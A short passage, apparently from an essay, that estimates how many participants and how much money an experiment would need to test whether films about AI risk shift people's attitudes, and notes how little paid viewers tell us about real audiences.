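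With the two labels for the forecast, the experiment would have seven groups. About 600 people in each would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between each version and the unrelated film, after allowing for the number of comparisons. If three in ten people didn't return after two weeks, the researchers would need to recruit about 6,000, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi did. Differences between formats are likely to be smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would take about four times as many people. The films would also cost far more than headlines rewritten by ChatGPT, which may be why nobody seems to have run the experiment.

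Even then, the result would apply to people who were paid to watch. People who choose to see a film about AI are different, and so is watching a film while the whole country is discussing it, as Americans did with *The Day After*.
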